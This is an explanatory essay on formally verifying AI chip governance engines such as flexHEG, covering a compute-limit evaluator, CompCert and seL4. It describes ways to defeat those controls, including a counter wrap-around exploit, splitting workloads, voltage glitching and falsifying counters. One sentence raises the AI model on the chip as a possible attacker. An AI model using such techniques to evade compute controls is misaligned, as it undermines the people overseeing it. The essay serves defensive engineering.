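# Formally verified policy engines and automated reasoning over access rules, with AI chip governance as the test case

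## What is an on-chip governance engine, and what would it mean to prove one correct?

An on-chip governance engine is a small computer, on or beside an AI accelerator, that enforces rules about what the accelerator may run. An accelerator is the specialised processor, usually a GPU, on which companies train and operate AI models. The engine receives the rules, measures how the owner uses the accelerator, and allows or blocks each workload depending on whether it complies. Researchers have proposed such engines mainly for agreements between parties that do not trust one another. For example, two states could each promise to keep their training runs under a certain size, and hardware in both countries would enforce the promise.

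That promise is only as reliable as the engine. A mistake in its software would be in every chip that carries it, and some of those chips would belong to governments with good reason to look for the mistake. Formal verification is a way to rule out such mistakes. Engineers write down precisely what a program should do, then prove that it does so in every case, using software that checks each step of the proof. How much of a governance engine this method could cover depends on what the engine consists of.

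### The flexHEG proposal

The most detailed public design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives an overview of the design, based on a concept by David Dalrymple, one of the paper's four authors. ARIA, a British public research funder, commissioned the work.

The engine runs on a guarantee processor, a general-purpose auxiliary processor that sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read the data and instructions that pass in either direction, and part of the chip's internal state. Its design is meant to be open source, so that a suspicious government can inspect it. A secure enclosure surrounds the guarantee processor and the AI chip. If its sensors detect an intrusion, the device erases its secrets, including the private key with which it signs statements about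 its own use. It can optionally also blow many microscopic fuses, which permanently disables the AI chip.

The guarantee processor's position determines how much of the workload it can observe. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) list memory contents, instructions, network traffic, built-in performance counters and power draw as possible sources of information. They see promise in an interlock, a component on the main data path that everything entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through. Third parties could build one by modifying the network interface controller, the card that links an accelerator to the rest of the data centre. An interlock lets designers treat the accelerator as a black box, but it has to keep up with heavy traffic.

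The rules can change after the chip ships. The device accepts an update only if enough parties on a preset list have signed it, and Petrie and Aarne would allow different updates to require different majorities. Replacing the whole firmware might take a supermajority, while changing one parameter within a preset range might take fewer signatures. The difference matters greatly for proofs, because a theorem about an evaluator, the program that takes a policy and a request and returns allow or deny, still holds if a number in the policy changes but not if the evaluator is replaced.

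To stop owners from ignoring updates, the device could refuse to operate when its last update is too old. Petrie and colleagues mention three months as an example of the limit. In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) wanted policies that could change perhaps every ten minutes, so that authorities could respond to an AI emergency.

His original concept was also stricter than the published one. The device would have been free of software bugs and would have reported to nobody, and each ruleset would have limited what later rulesets could do. Petrie and colleagues judge this infeasible for early versions. They say restricting future rules would require a formal language for rules, exact definitions in that language of terms like "backdoor" and "phoning home", and a bottom layer of firmware that nobody can update. A proof would be most valuable for that layer, because it would have to be correct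 when it left the factory.

Some on-chip proposals are much simpler. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of redundant security blocks through the accelerator, so that the chip works only while they receive authorisation. The basic design has no policy language that could be misread, but it can therefore do little more than turn the chip on or off.

### Where the work stood at the end of 2026

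Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG devices ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, but that now looks out of reach. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty mechanisms, classifies on-chip metering, including flexHEG, as "requires R&D", meaning it is plausible but has no working prototypes. The survey repeats an estimate that development by leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years for deployment to become wide enough to matter.

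Some prototype hardware exists. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements, and a team listed in the PL Network directory reports that it has demonstrated prototypes while working to design tamper-proof, policy-enforcing hardware. Neither description mentions a formal proof. No publicly known prototype is claimed to have one, though private work may exist.

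The published roadmap does not include a machine-checked proof either. For the guarantee processor, Petrie and Aarne budget 10 to 40 person-years of design work and call for audits and red-teaming (attacks by friendly experts). The lack of a proof is a little surprising, because the companion report on treaties, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), singles out firmware, software and the processor's logical design as good candidates for checking after the fact, and physical defences as much less suitable. It names three possible foundations: OpenTitan and Caliptra, which are open-source designs for security hardware, and seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof. Dalrymple is more confident still, and holds that software without exploitable bugs is already known to be possible.

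### One rule, from signature to enforcement

An example rule is "allow a workload while cumulative operations stay below 10^26 and the licence has not expired". The limit is realistic, since the EU AI Act, as Ansari notes, attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and Petrie and Aarne use 10^26 as an example limit. The rule includes an expiry date because a device's owner controls what information reaches it and could block any message ordering it to stop. Petrie and colleagues observe that the only reliable remote off-switch is therefore a permission that runs out.

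Representatives of the parties agree on the text and sign it. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for licensing deployed AI agents, puts similar content into its signed licence: a model's identity, a compute budget, a time window and a policy. It also treats custody of the signing key as a separate trust assumption, because the chip accepts whoever holds the key as the authority.

The file can reach the device over a network or by hand. An update check counts the valid signatures from distinct authorised signers. If there are too few, the old rule stays in force. Otherwise, a parser turns the bytes into a structure with a limit, a comparison and a date. The signatures establish who approved the bytes, but they don't guarantee that the device will interpret them as the signers intended. In C and Python, for instance, `10^26` means a bitwise exclusive-or and equals 16. A parser that used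 that convention would read a treaty limit of 10^26 as 16, and the chip would refuse nearly everything.

Meanwhile, a usage counter adds up operations. At the roughly 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second that Petrie and Aarne give for Nvidia's H100, one accelerator would take about 1,600 years to reach the limit of 10^26. The count therefore has to cover every device that contributed to the workload, so the engines pass running totals to one another along with the data. The counter also has to be large enough to hold the total. A 64-bit counter, a common size, overflows at about 1.8 × 10^19, which the same H100 reaches in under three hours. Petrie and Aarne set aside 12 bytes, enough to count to nearly 8 × 10^28.

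The evaluator receives the policy, the count, the size of the requested workload and the time from a secure clock. If it returns "allow", the interlock passes the data and the count goes up. If it returns "deny", the interlock holds the data back, so the accelerator has nothing to process.

### What a proof would establish

Ten lines of Python-like code are enough to show the main ideas. Here `ops` is the number of operations that a workload would add.

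```
def evaluate(policy, used, ops, now):
    if now >= policy.expiry:
        return DENY
    if used + ops >= policy.limit:
        return DENY
    return ALLOW

def handle(policy, chip, ops, now):
    if evaluate(policy, chip.used, ops, now) == ALLOW:
        chip.used = chip.used + ops
        release(ops)
```

A specification is a mathematical statement of what a program should do. The specification for `evaluate` is that the result is ALLOW if and only if `now < policy.expiry` and `used + ops < policy.limit`, where the quantities are non-negative whole numbers of any size. A program has functional correctness if it meets its specification on every input. For a program this small, the specification is nearly a copy of the code. In larger programs the two differ more, and people have to read and agree on the specification.

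An invariant is a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. One candidate is that `chip.used` is always below `policy.limit`, which can be proved by induction if the policy never changes. A new chip has a count of zero, which is below any positive limit. Only one line changes the count, and it runs only after `evaluate` has confirmed that the new value is below the limit. But if the parties cut the limit to 10^25 when a chip has already counted 5 × 10^25, the invariant becomes false although nobody has cheated. A better statement is that a workload starts only if the count, including that workload, stays below the limit in force at that moment. Attempts at proof often reveal flaws of this kind, in the statement being proved rather than in the code.

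Real processors compute with numbers of limited size. Suppose the version of the program on the guarantee processor stores counts in 96 bits, so that a sum of 2^96 or more wraps around to a smaller number. A refinement proof shows that every step this concrete program can take matches a step the abstract program could take, so the concrete program never does anything the abstract one forbids.

The refinement proof fails here because the steps match only if `used + ops` is below 2^96, and no line checks that. An attacker can exploit the gap in any design where developers declare their computations to the engine, an option Petrie and Aarne consider. Suppose a developer whose count stands at 5 × 10^25 declares a workload of 2^96 − 10^25 operations. The machine's sum wraps round to 4 × 10^25, `evaluate` returns ALLOW, and the count falls by 10^25. The invariant about the limit stays true, so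 proving only that invariant would not have revealed the attack. Adding a check that `ops` is below the limit fixes the code and allows the refinement proof to succeed, as long as no policy sets a limit above 2^95.

A test, by contrast, runs the program on one input and compares the answer with the expected one. Engineers who tested the faulty evaluator on plausible workloads, up to 10^27 operations, would not see the error even after a billion tests, because the sum wraps only near 8 × 10^28. There are 2^192 possible pairs of count and request, far too many to run. A proof covers them all by reasoning about symbols instead of values, including the implausible workloads that an attacker might try. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) adds that earlier governance proposals focus on unauthorised human users and overlook another possible attacker, the AI model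 running on the chip.

The trusted computing base is everything that a security claim depends on but the proof does not cover. For these ten lines, it includes the compiler, the processor, the memory that holds the count, the clock, the signing keys, the enclosure and the program that checked the proof. It also includes the specification, since a proof against a wrong specification gives no protection. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack on secure boot, the start-up check that firmware carries a valid signature. The attacker disturbs the supply voltage at the exact moment of the comparison, and the check passes. A proof about the signature-checking code can be valid and still not rule out this attack, because it assumes that the processor executes each instruction as documented.

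### Proof assistants and SMT solvers

A proof assistant, such as Isabelle/HOL, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, is software in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs, and the software checks every inference. Its language can express most of mathematics, including claims about loops that never end and data of unlimited size. But the user has to find the right invariant, split the problem into cases and supply the steps that the software cannot fill in. In most proof assistants, a small core does the final checking, so a bug elsewhere in the software cannot let a false theorem through.

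FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with academic and industry partners, is a recent example of the method in use. It runs off-chip and produces cryptographic evidence that a particular language model generated a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team proved properties of the protocol in Lean and wrote two programs to check the evidence: a slow one in Lean, with a theorem about what it accepts, and one in C++ for daily use. The two agreed on every test, which is good evidence but not a refinement proof. The team does not promise that its paper, Lean protocol and running code all match, and somebody has to read the Lean statements by hand to find out.

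An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a formula over numbers, bit patterns or strings and automatically searches for values that make it true. To find the wrap-around bug, the user asks for two 96-bit values, `used` and `ops`, whose machine sum is below the limit while their true sum is not. The solver returns such a pair, which an attacker could use to exceed the limit. After the bug is fixed, the solver reports that no such pair exists. This result covers every possible pair of values, and nobody has to devise a proof.

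The user's work is to encode the problem in the kinds of formula the solver handles. Loops usually need a fixed bound or a hand-written invariant, and after a seemingly harmless change to a formula, a solver that took one second may return no answer at all. The user also has to trust the solver, which is a large and intricate program, unless it produces a certificate that a small checker can confirm.

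An automatic analysis is sound if every property it reports holds. For example, if a sound analysis reports that the rules never admit an expired licence, they never do. An analysis is complete if it never misses a property that holds. Soundness alone does not make an analysis useful, because one that always returns "don't know" never reports anything false.

### The evaluator, the rules and the measurements

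A manufacturer that called its governance engine "verified" could mean several things, and an engine could be verified in one sense but fail badly in another.

Part of proving the engine correct is proving that its evaluator follows the rules of the policy language. The wrap-around bug is a case where it doesn't. The evaluator is one program that rarely changes, so months of work in a proof assistant may be worthwhile. The finished proof covers every policy that anyone later loads.

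Even a perfect evaluator will enforce a badly drafted rule, so the rules must also be checked against what their drafters intended. If a drafter writes "or" where the parties agreed on "and", an expired licence no longer matters as long as the count is low. An SMT-based analysis can find that mistake, provided someone has written down the property "never allow a workload after expiry". A rule can also have loopholes when its wording is exactly as agreed. If "workload" means a single run, a developer can stop just short of 10^26, save the model and continue in a "new" workload. Petrie and Aarne would slow this down with delays of months. An analysis would catch it only if somebody had stated a property about chains of runs. With a new policy every ten minutes, as in Dalrymple's version, nobody could write a proof by hand for each, and only automatic analysis would keep up. Some intentions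 cannot be written as technical rules. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for software vulnerabilities, where the device cannot determine whether the user means to repair them or exploit them.

The ten lines take `used` and `now` as given, so proving them correct does not show that those values are accurate. Ansari warns that the performance counters on current chips are accessible through firmware interfaces and were designed for debugging. Petrie and Aarne worry that a sophisticated attacker could falsify what the guarantee processor reads from the accelerator's memory over an external connection, and they suggest recomputing a random sample of results as a check. If the device counts clock cycles instead of using a real clock, an owner can also leave it idle and save up permitted use for later. Proofs can help with part of this, because a counter is a circuit and engineers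 can verify circuits. But a proof cannot establish that the finished chip still matches the verified design after a well-funded laboratory has had a year to tamper with it.

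## What did CompCert prove about a compiler, and where were bugs still found?

A compiler must translate the ten-line evaluator into machine instructions before a processor can run it. If the compiler makes a mistake, the translated program may lack properties that engineers proved about the source code. A patched version of GCC, the usual compiler on Linux, shipped with Ubuntu and miscompiled a small function so that it evaluated 1 as greater than 255. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) report that bug and more than 300 others in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*.

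Makers of safety-critical software have often guarded against compiler bugs by switching off optimisations and reviewing the compiler's output by hand. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Leroy (2009) argues that this is costly and doesn't fully solve the problem. He instead presents CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Researchers had been proving small compilers correct since 1967, starting with one for arithmetic expressions. CompCert handles most of C and produces reasonably fast assembly code, the readable form of machine instructions.

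### The theorem

To state that a translation is correct, one needs a semantics for both languages, which is a mathematical definition of what every program in a language does. In CompCert's semantics, a program's behaviour consists of whether it terminates, runs forever or "goes wrong", along with a trace of its inputs and outputs. A program goes wrong when it performs an operation that the semantics leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array.

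Write S for the source program, C for the assembly code and S ⇓ B for "S runs with behaviour B". The theorem is:

```
If  Comp(S) = OK(C)  and  S ⇓ B  and  B is not a "going wrong" behaviour,
then  C ⇓ B.
```

So if compilation succeeds and the source program does not go wrong, the assembly code behaves as the source program does. Users want a slightly different guarantee, that the assembly code never does anything the source forbids. This follows because Leroy's version of the theorem covers deterministic programs, which have exactly one behaviour for given inputs. If the source has behaviour B, the theorem shows that the assembly code also has behaviour B, and because it is deterministic, it has no other.

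The theorem does not ensure that compilation will succeed, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. It also covers only the behaviours in the definition, which do not include running time or power draw. The theorem would still hold if an attacker recovered a signing key by timing the guarantee processor.

The 2009 version took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq (now Rocq). The compiler's algorithms made up 14% of those lines and the correctness proof 76%. On a small set of benchmarks that Leroy assembled himself, CompCert's output ran 12% slower than GCC's at optimisation level 2 and more than twice as fast as GCC's without optimisation.

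### Proving one pass by simulation

Compilers work in passes, each of which makes one kind of change. The register allocation pass, for example, determines which variables can share a register, one of the few fast storage slots inside a processor. This is necessary because earlier passes don't limit the number of variables a program can use.

Take a fragment that computes how much of a compute budget would remain after a workload:

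```
1:  sum  = used + ops            1:  r1 = r1 + r2
2:  left = limit - sum           2:  r1 = r3 - r1
3:  return left                  3:  return r1
```

On the right, the allocator has put `used`, `sum` and `left` in register r1, `ops` in r2 and `limit` in r3. To show that the two columns agree, the proof defines when a state of the original program matches a state of the new one. The obvious definition is that every variable has the same value as its register, but this fails after one line, as the numbers show:

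| About to run | Original program | New program | Variables still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | used = 5, ops = 2, limit = 10 | r1 = 5, r2 = 2, r3 = 10 | used, ops, limit |
| Line 2 | as above, and sum = 7 | r1 = 7, r2 = 2, r3 = 10 | sum, limit |
| Line 3 | as above, and left = 3 | r1 = 3, r2 = 2, r3 = 10 | left |

Before line 2, `used` is still 5 while its register holds 7. This is harmless because no later line reads `used`. The definition that works therefore requires a variable to match its register only if the program will read that variable again before overwriting it.

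The rest of the proof is a case analysis. For every kind of instruction, Leroy shows that if two states match and the original program takes a step, the new program can take a step with the same inputs and outputs, and the resulting states match. Since the two programs start in matching states, induction extends the match to the whole run. Computer scientists call this argument a simulation. In other passes, one original step may correspond to several new ones, or to none if the pass has deleted an instruction. If there are none, the proof must also show that the original can't keep running forever while the new program takes no steps.

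The passes then compose, so if the first preserves behaviour from language L1 to L2 and the second from L2 to L3, together they preserve it from L1 to L3. In 2009 CompCert had 14 passes and eight intermediate languages, some of which, Leroy remarks, exist only to make the proofs easier. The final theorem is stated using only the semantics of C and assembly. Nobody has to trust the definitions of the intermediate languages, because an error in one would either break a proof or have no effect on the final result.

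### Checking the output instead of the compiler

If the allocator had put `sum` in r3, line 1 would have overwritten `limit`, and line 2 would have computed 7 − 7. Good allocators use intricate heuristics to avoid such clashes while keeping as many variables as possible in registers, and Leroy found the allocator he wanted to use hard to prove correct.

Each time CompCert compiled a program, an unverified routine assigned variables to registers. A small checker, written and proved correct in Coq, then checked that no two variables needed at the same time shared a location, and that integers and floating-point numbers went to registers of the right type. If the check failed, compilation stopped with an error.

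In this method, called translation validation, a validator takes a source program and its translation and returns true only if it can establish that they agree. If engineers prove the validator correct, an unproven translator combined with it gives the same guarantee as a proven one. The drawback is that the validator may reject some correct translations. Since version 2.0, in 2013, CompCert has used a register allocator built around this kind of check. The seL4 team applies the idea to the whole output of GCC.

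### Six CPU-years of random programs

Yang and colleagues tested the theorem independently. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs. A test script compiles each program with several compilers, runs the results and compares the outputs, a method known as differential testing. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and a majority vote usually identifies it.

The vote is meaningful only if each program has a single correct output. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, after which a compiler may do anything, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where it may choose among several options. Csmith avoids both by tracking, as it writes the program, what every pointer can refer to and by adding run-time checks around risky arithmetic. Each program finishes by printing a checksum of its global variables.

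Over three years the team tested 11 compilers and reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler, including several that developers routinely use for safety-critical embedded systems, crashed on at least one valid program and silently produced wrong code for another. The commercial compilers failed within hours. The team reported 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the other large open-source compiler. Of these 281 bugs, 95 produced wrong code and the rest caused crashes. The largest group, at least 124, was in the middle end, the part that optimises programs. But 23 appeared even with optimisation switched off, so switching it off does not prevent all compiler bugs.

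In about six CPU-years of testing, Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's middle end. It found six bugs that silently produced wrong code, all in the unverified front end, which reads the C text and prepares it for the proven passes. One affected the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the answer should be 1, but CompCert 1.6 returned 0. A policy evaluator with a similar fault could deny a request it should allow.

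Two more bugs came from an incomplete description of the processor. CompCert's proof was valid for its model of the PowerPC chip, but the model omitted the requirement that a certain offset fit in 16 bits. The compiler could therefore emit an instruction with an offset of −44,432. The assembler, which turns assembly text into binary code, rejected it.

CompCert performs fewer optimisations than GCC or LLVM, but this can explain at most part of why it had fewer bugs, because Yang and colleagues found TCC, a very simple compiler that barely optimises, much buggier than GCC. A larger reservation is that Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or function pointers. For the part of C they covered, the result is strong evidence that the proof worked.

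### What lies outside the proof

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) gives the most thorough account of the remaining gaps. It covers the official releases and two research variants, and traces known bugs to their sources, none of which was in a verified part of the compiler.

| Trusted part | Its role | Problems known by 2022 |
|---|---|---|
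| C semantics | Defines what a C program means | Minor departures from the C standard |
| Preprocessing and elaboration | Turn C text into the form where the proof starts | Two bugs in rare cases |
| Coq's proof checker | Confirms the proof | About one critical bug a year in Coq, none known to have affected CompCert |
| Extraction and the OCaml compiler | Turn the Coq code into a program that runs | None known to cause wrong code |
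| Expansion and printing of assembly | Replace compound instructions with real ones and write them as text | Most of the bugs |
| Assembler and linker | Produce the binary and join its parts | Outside CompCert, usually GCC's or LLVM's |
| Processor model and calling conventions | Describe the instructions and how separately compiled functions exchange data | A few subtle errors |

The bugs in the last step were ordinary mistakes. In a research variant for the Kalray KVX processor, the printing code wrote "and" where the compiler had chosen "nand", its negation. The assembler accepted the output because both are valid instructions. In the official compiler, the code for copying a block of memory could use the wrong registers on four processor families without warning the user. Monniaux and Boulmé think ordinary systematic testing would have caught such errors. They add that academics have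 put much effort into removing extraction from the trusted parts, although no known bug came from extraction.

A wrong assumption can also be harmless until the compiler changes. On several processors, CompCert's specification omitted some registers that compound instructions overwrite, including the one that holds the return address after a function call. This probably never produced wrong code, because the compiler kept nothing important in those registers. But if a developer had added a common optimisation that relies on the return address staying in its register, every proof would still have succeeded and the compiled program would have been wrong.

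Monniaux and Boulmé worry little about Coq's own bugs, because someone is very unlikely to prove a false theorem about an optimisation by accidentally exploiting one. They assume that CompCert's developers would not do so on purpose. Rival governments sharing a governance engine might not assume the same of each other's engineers. These governments could at least rerun the proof themselves, and since CompCert 3.5 (2019) they can also recheck all of it with a separate program.

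### The compiler in 2026

Some of these gaps have closed. The CompCert project's release news lists a verified parser in 2014, a verified type checker in 2015 and a treatment of programs compiled in separate files in 2016. In 2021, version 3.10 extended the proof to bit fields, which are variables a few bits wide that firmware often uses for hardware settings. It also fixed the memory-copying bug.

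The end of the compiler remains its weakest part. The changelog in CompCert (2025) lists a 2024 fix for a wrong subtraction instruction in the code that reserves stack memory on Windows. That code belongs to the unproven expansion step where Monniaux and Boulmé had found most of the bugs. Version 3.12 also added more unverified code, an optional rewrite for an unusual form of C's `switch` statement.

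There are only partial remedies for the assembler and linker. AbsInt, which sells CompCert, offers a tool that compares the final binary with CompCert's assembly code for some processors. A research project, CompCertELF, built a verified assembler for x86 processors and a verified linker for a 32-bit subset.

Version 3.17 came out in February 2026, and industry now relies on CompCert for critical software. AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) concerns a flight computer for ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. For the first time, a manufacturer could count the use of a compiler as part of the evidence that source and compiled code have the same properties, which aviation rules require for critical software. The project describes the qualification as a huge effort. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026)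 describes a similar use in control software for nuclear plants. The software's developers avoid every CompCert extension that lacks a proof.

### What firmware authors gain

If engineers prove that the C source of a governance engine never releases a workload over the limit, and that claim concerns only observable behaviour, CompCert's theorem extends it to the assembly code. Nobody has to prove the claim again after a change to the code generator. However, the source proof has to use the same C semantics as CompCert. It also has to allow for the limits of CompCert's model, which has no concurrency and treats memory as infinite, while a guarantee processor may run several tasks at once in a small memory. The theorem covers only code compiled before delivery. Code that a device downloads and translates itself needs a verified JIT compiler, and researchers have built some on CompCert.

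CompCert preserves mistakes in the source program. C defines unsigned arithmetic to wrap around, so the evaluator's wrap-around bug is well-defined behaviour, and CompCert would reproduce it in the compiled code.

CompCert's guarantee does not hold once a program's behaviour is undefined. If a malformed policy file makes the parser read past the end of its buffer, the theorem does not constrain what the assembly code does next. Yang and colleagues describe a case from Google's Native Client, a system for confining untrusted code. A routine tidying of its source introduced a shift by 32 places on 32-bit numbers, which C leaves undefined, and as a result an ordinary compiler reduced a security check to an instruction that does nothing. To rely on CompCert's theorem, the developers of a governance engine would first have to prove that no input can lead their source code into an undefined operation.

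## What do the seL4 proofs cover, and what do they assume?

Proving that no input can trigger undefined behaviour is realistic for a short evaluator, but much harder for all the other firmware that might share its guarantee processor, such as a network driver, a parser for policy files and the code that signs usage reports. If these programs share memory, an attacker who exploits a bug in the network driver can overwrite the usage count. The evaluator's proof does not rule this out, because it assumes that nothing else changes the count.

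An operating system's kernel keeps programs apart and runs in the processor's most privileged mode, so a bug in it can undo every other protection. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented a kernel of the same name with a machine-checked proof of functional correctness, to their knowledge the first for a complete general-purpose kernel.

### What a microkernel does

In a conventional system such as Linux, drivers, file systems and network code all run inside the kernel. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, says mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code and cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines. A microkernel contains only the code that needs the processor's privileged mode, and everything else runs as ordinary processes. seL4 is a microkernel with 10,000 to 12,000 lines. It provides threads, separate address spaces, messages between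 processes and interrupt delivery, but no file system or networking.

seL4 controls access through capabilities. A capability is a record in the kernel's memory that identifies one object, such as a page of memory or a message channel, and lists what its holder may do with that object. A process can request an operation on an object only by referring to a capability it holds for that object.

On a guarantee processor, the evaluator would hold a capability to the page that stores the count. The network driver would hold a capability to a channel for passing requests to the evaluator, but not to that page. An attacker who took over the driver could send false requests or withhold real ones, but could not change the count. If the evaluator shares its processor and memory with other firmware, something such as a kernel has to enforce this separation. A designer could do without the kernel by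 giving the evaluator its own processor and memory.

### From specification to machine code

Klein and colleagues described the kernel at three levels of detail. The way it chooses which thread to run next shows the difference:

| Layer | Size | Choice of the next thread |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines of Isabelle/HOL | Any runnable thread, or the idle thread |
| Executable specification | 13,000 lines of Isabelle/HOL | The first runnable thread in a search from the highest priority to the lowest |
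| C code | 8,700 lines | The same search, over queues built from pointers |

The team first wrote the middle layer as a prototype in Haskell, a high-level programming language, and ran it on a simulated processor. A tool translated the prototype into Isabelle/HOL, and programmers rewrote it by hand in C for speed. As with CompCert's intermediate languages, nobody has to trust the prototype or the translation.

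The final theorem is that the C code refines the abstract specification. Klein and colleagues show that for every step the C code can take, the executable specification allows a matching step, and they prove the same between the executable and abstract specifications. The proof starts from the concrete side because the abstract specification deliberately leaves choices open. CompCert's simulation starts from the source program and relies on determinism, so that approach would not work for seL4.

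The abstract description of scheduling leaves choices open, so a kernel that always ran the idle thread would satisfy it. Nobody can therefore prove from that description alone that the evaluator ever runs. In a governance engine this would be a nuisance rather than a breach, provided the interlock blocks everything until the evaluator returns "allow".

The proof covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones because it allows user programs to do anything with the memory and registers they can reach. No system call can therefore crash the kernel, trap it in an endless loop or exploit a buffer overflow in it, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. Before the main work on the C proof began, student projects and work on an x86 version had found 16 defects in the code. Work on the proof uncovered another 144. In one, the interrupt controller returned 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was waiting,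 but a line of code checked for zero instead.

In 2009 the proof stopped at the C code and assumed that GCC compiled it correctly. The project has since added an automatic tool that proves, for a given build, that GCC's machine code behaves as the C proof assumes the C code does. This avoids a difficulty with CompCert, where the compiler and the source proof must use the same semantics for C. It also removes the need to trust the linker. However, the tool uses SMT solvers, and the seL4 Foundation acknowledges in *What the Proofs Assume* that two of them do not give the same assurance as a proof assistant.

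### One invariant across a system call

Most of the work in the proof linking the two specifications went into proving invariants. For example, the kernel must reuse memory safely, because a mistake would let a process edit the kernel's own records.

Free memory in seL4 belongs to whichever process holds an "untyped" capability to it. To create a thread, the process has the kernel retype some of that memory into a thread object, where the kernel keeps the thread's registers and other private data. Later the process may delete the thread and have the memory retyped as an ordinary page that it can write to. If any part of the kernel still treated the page as a thread object, the process could forge that private data. The kernel prevents this by maintaining the invariant that every reference it might still use points to an object of the expected type.

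The kernel doesn't search all of memory for leftover references, which would be slow. It keeps capabilities in a tree, each below the one it came from, and checks only that nothing is left below the untyped capability U:

```
Thread in use          Thread deleted         Memory reused

free memory U          free memory U          free memory U
  └─ thread T                                   └─ page P
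```

This quick check is sufficient because of three other invariants:

- An object that holds references to other objects always has a capability pointing to it.
- A capability to an object inside U's memory is always below U in the tree.
- If object X refers to object Y, then Y holds a reference that leads back to X.

Suppose nothing is below U, but some object X still refers to an old object Y in U's memory. Then Y holds a reference that leads back to X. Since Y holds a reference, a capability to Y must exist, and it must be below U. But nothing is below U, so no such X exists, and the kernel can safely retype the memory.

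The proof must also show that the system call leaves these invariants true for the next call. The new page P holds no references to kernel objects, and the kernel places P's capability below U, so all three still hold. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants and showed that every kernel operation preserves them. Even a small new feature can take a lot of work to verify, because any new operation might break an existing invariant.

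### What stops a process from exceeding its permissions

If the abstract specification let any process write to any page, a correct implementation would allow it too. The project therefore proved separate theorems that a process cannot modify data (integrity) or learn it (confidentiality) without authorisation.

Suppose an attacker controls the network driver and wants to reset the count. If the driver writes to the count's address, the processor raises a fault, because the page holding the count is not in the driver's address space. If the driver asks the kernel to add that page, the kernel refuses, because the driver has no capability for it. The integrity theorem covers every sequence of such attempts. *seL4 Enforces Integrity* illustrates the theorem with a device that switches one terminal between networks of different secrecy levels. Like an interlock, the device uses a small trusted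 program to control what passes between untrusted parties.

The attacker may instead want the key that signs usage reports. Confidentiality requires that what the driver can observe does not depend on the key. Refinement does not automatically preserve this property in the C code. The abstract specification allows any runnable thread to run next, so a kernel could satisfy the specification and still reveal one bit of the key by using that bit to choose between two threads. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *seL4*, completed a confidentiality proof that applies to the kernel's 8,830 lines of C.

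Both theorems depend on how developers set up the system. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, integrity between two components requires that neither has write access to the other. Confidentiality holds only between "domains", groups of threads that take turns on a fixed timetable. Developers can specify which component gets which capabilities, and on some versions of seL4 a program with its own proof sets up the system to match at start-up. But if they mistakenly give the network driver access to the count, the kernel will allow that access. The theorems also don't protect the count from bugs in the evaluator, because the evaluator is authorised to change it.

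### The assumptions, on an accelerator

The seL4 Foundation reports no functional-correctness defects in verified code since 2009, but it has found small defects in every class of code that the proofs don't cover. The foundation is not neutral, but the code is public and the foundation's release notes describe serious faults. Its list of the proofs' assumptions is therefore a good guide to where an attacker would look.

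The proof assumes that the kernel's assembly code is correct. This code, about 340 lines on Arm processors and a similar number elsewhere, handles entry to the kernel, exit from it and direct access to the hardware. It includes the context switch, which saves one thread's registers and loads another's. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a register that the switch did not handle properly in hypervisor mode, the mode for running guest operating systems. One guest's value could overwrite another's, even in versions of seL4 with proofs. A chip designer who gave the guarantee processor extra registers, for example to control the interlock, would have to extend the assembly code and check it by means other than the proof.

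**Hardware.** The proofs assume that the processor follows its formal description, operates within its limits, and is not tampered with. Most seL4 users can accept this because they own the machine and want it to work, but the owner of a governed accelerator may want the kernel's protections to fail. A voltage glitch like the one used against secure boot violates the assumption, and the proofs then no longer guarantee anything about how the kernel behaves.

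**Caches and address translation.** The proof assumes that the kernel correctly manages caches, which hold copies of recently used memory, and the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), which holds recent translations from a program's addresses to physical ones. In July 2026 the seL4 Foundation fixed a fault that let a process crash the whole system by requesting cache maintenance on a page that was no longer mapped. The fault had been in every earlier release for 32-bit Arm, including those with proofs. On an accelerator, if the interlock writes the latest count to memory but the guarantee processor reads an old copy from its cache, a correct evaluator will approve a workload based on an outdated count.

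The proof starts after about 1,200 lines of **boot code** have set up the kernel and created the first capabilities, from which all later ones derive. A mistake in this code could therefore grant access that no later step would check. The seL4 team once verified the design of an earlier version of the code. A governance engine would also depend on the chip's secure boot to load the right kernel.

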